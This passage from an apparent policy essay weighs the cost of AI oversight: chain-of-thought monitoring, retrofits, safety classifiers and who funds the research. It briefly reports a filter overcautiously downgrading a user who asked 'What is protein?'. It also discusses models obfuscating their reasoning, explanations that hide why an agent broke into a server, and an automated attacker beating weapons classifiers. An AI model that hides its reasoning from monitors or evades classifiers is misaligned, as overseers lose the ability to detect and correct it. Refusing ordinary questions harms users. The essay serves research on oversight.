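*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers a more promising candidate. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to make its reasoning look safe too, even if the training never scores the reasoning. The paper introduces two remedies, which improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training, the method a company would otherwise use. If the result holds for leading models, companies would have a selfish reason to adopt the remedies.

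### Where a cheap retrofit can fail

A translator may write a tidy argument that has little to do with how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee's translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but they didn't measure whether it kept the solver's steps. In mathematics this hardly matters, because a proof can be checked no matter how the solver found it. But if an agent breaks into a server, investigators want to know why, and a translator that has learned to be convincing might give them an innocent explanation.

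Training the reasoning itself avoids some of this problem. Anwar and colleagues found that, after the retrofit, outputs in the programming and customer-service tests depended more on the reasoning and agreed with it more often. They did not find greater dependence in the tests with harmful requests. Even a close connection between reasoning and output may not be enough for monitoring to work. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that the two must share information, but that a monitor may still fail to extract or interpret it.

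Results from small models may also not carry over to leading ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the largest model in these retraining experiments, and nobody has published similar retraining of a model like Astra. Anwar and colleagues' method has to score each output against several chains of thought, which would take much more compute when the output is hours of work by an agent. They also don't know whether the gains would survive further training. Anthropic's classifiers partly address the concern about scale, since they came to need less compute in a system of commercial size, but a probe that detects weapons questions is much simpler than a retrained model.

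Companies may use the computing power they save to develop riskier capabilities, as some models of AI races predict. If the overhead of a safeguard falls from 23.7% to 1%, the developer frees about 18% of the computing power it was using. The temptation to use that for riskier work is a reason to control what companies do with their agents, but it isn't much of a reason to keep overhead high, because a developer in a hurry will drop a safeguard that takes a lot of computing power.

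The most serious obstacle is reasoning that a model never wrote down. A translator can't recover the missing steps and may make them up. Training a model to write more informative reasoning might make it state what it is about to do without revealing why. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, predicts that monitoring chains of thought will probably never be easier than it is now.

Some researchers want to make models write more instead. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop its internal computation early when the next word is easy to predict, which would leave less room for hidden reasoning. The extra writing would take computing power and time, so it would be a sacrifice for a developer that values Astra's brevity. Oskin (2026) goes further in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, building a network from parts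 with a readable meaning. It performed as well as a conventional network in Oskin's tests, but Oskin hasn't yet measured whether it is worse at combining ideas in unfamiliar ways. A developer would have to choose such a design before training, so it can't help with models that already exist.

Oversight takes engineers' time as well as computing power, because even an efficient filter does nothing until someone connects it to a system. Anthropic did not run its weapons classifiers on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during the 11 months when the classifiers were off.

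False alarms annoy customers as well. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5 ran without interruption from the filters, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes. But one user was switched to a weaker model after asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the question later got a normal answer. The filters also need constant work. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human attacks on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, usually in a day or two instead of weeks or months.

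### Who has reason to pay for the research

A developer will pay to make oversight cheaper if it expects to use it anyway. Anthropic's own policy required adequate safeguards before it could sell its more dangerous models, so every saving on classifiers made those models cheaper to run. A law requiring safeguards could give less willing companies the same incentive. Cheap retrofits may therefore depend on rules more than the strategy suggests, because a company that can skip oversight has little reason to spend on improving it.

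A careful developer also has a reason to publish its methods. If rivals can add the same check for almost nothing, the careful developer is less likely to lose customers to a rival without one. But each developer would prefer somebody else to do the research, since everyone can use the published result. Developers therefore usually spend too little on it, which is a good argument for public funding.

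Some of the work already comes from outside the leading laboratories. A South Korean government grant for graduate education in AI supported Kim and Lee. Anwar did the research while at the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Fu and colleagues work at Yale. Governments that buy AI from abroad have a particular interest in such work because they are exposed to the AI's failures but have little influence over its design.

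Outside researchers can develop these methods on open models, but they can't test them on Astra or Claude without the developers' help. The most useful experiment would be to retrofit a leading model and publish how much accuracy it loses and how much computing power and time the retrofit takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each do this now. A government testing center could also do it if a developer gave it permission to retrain a model. The government could pay for the computing power.
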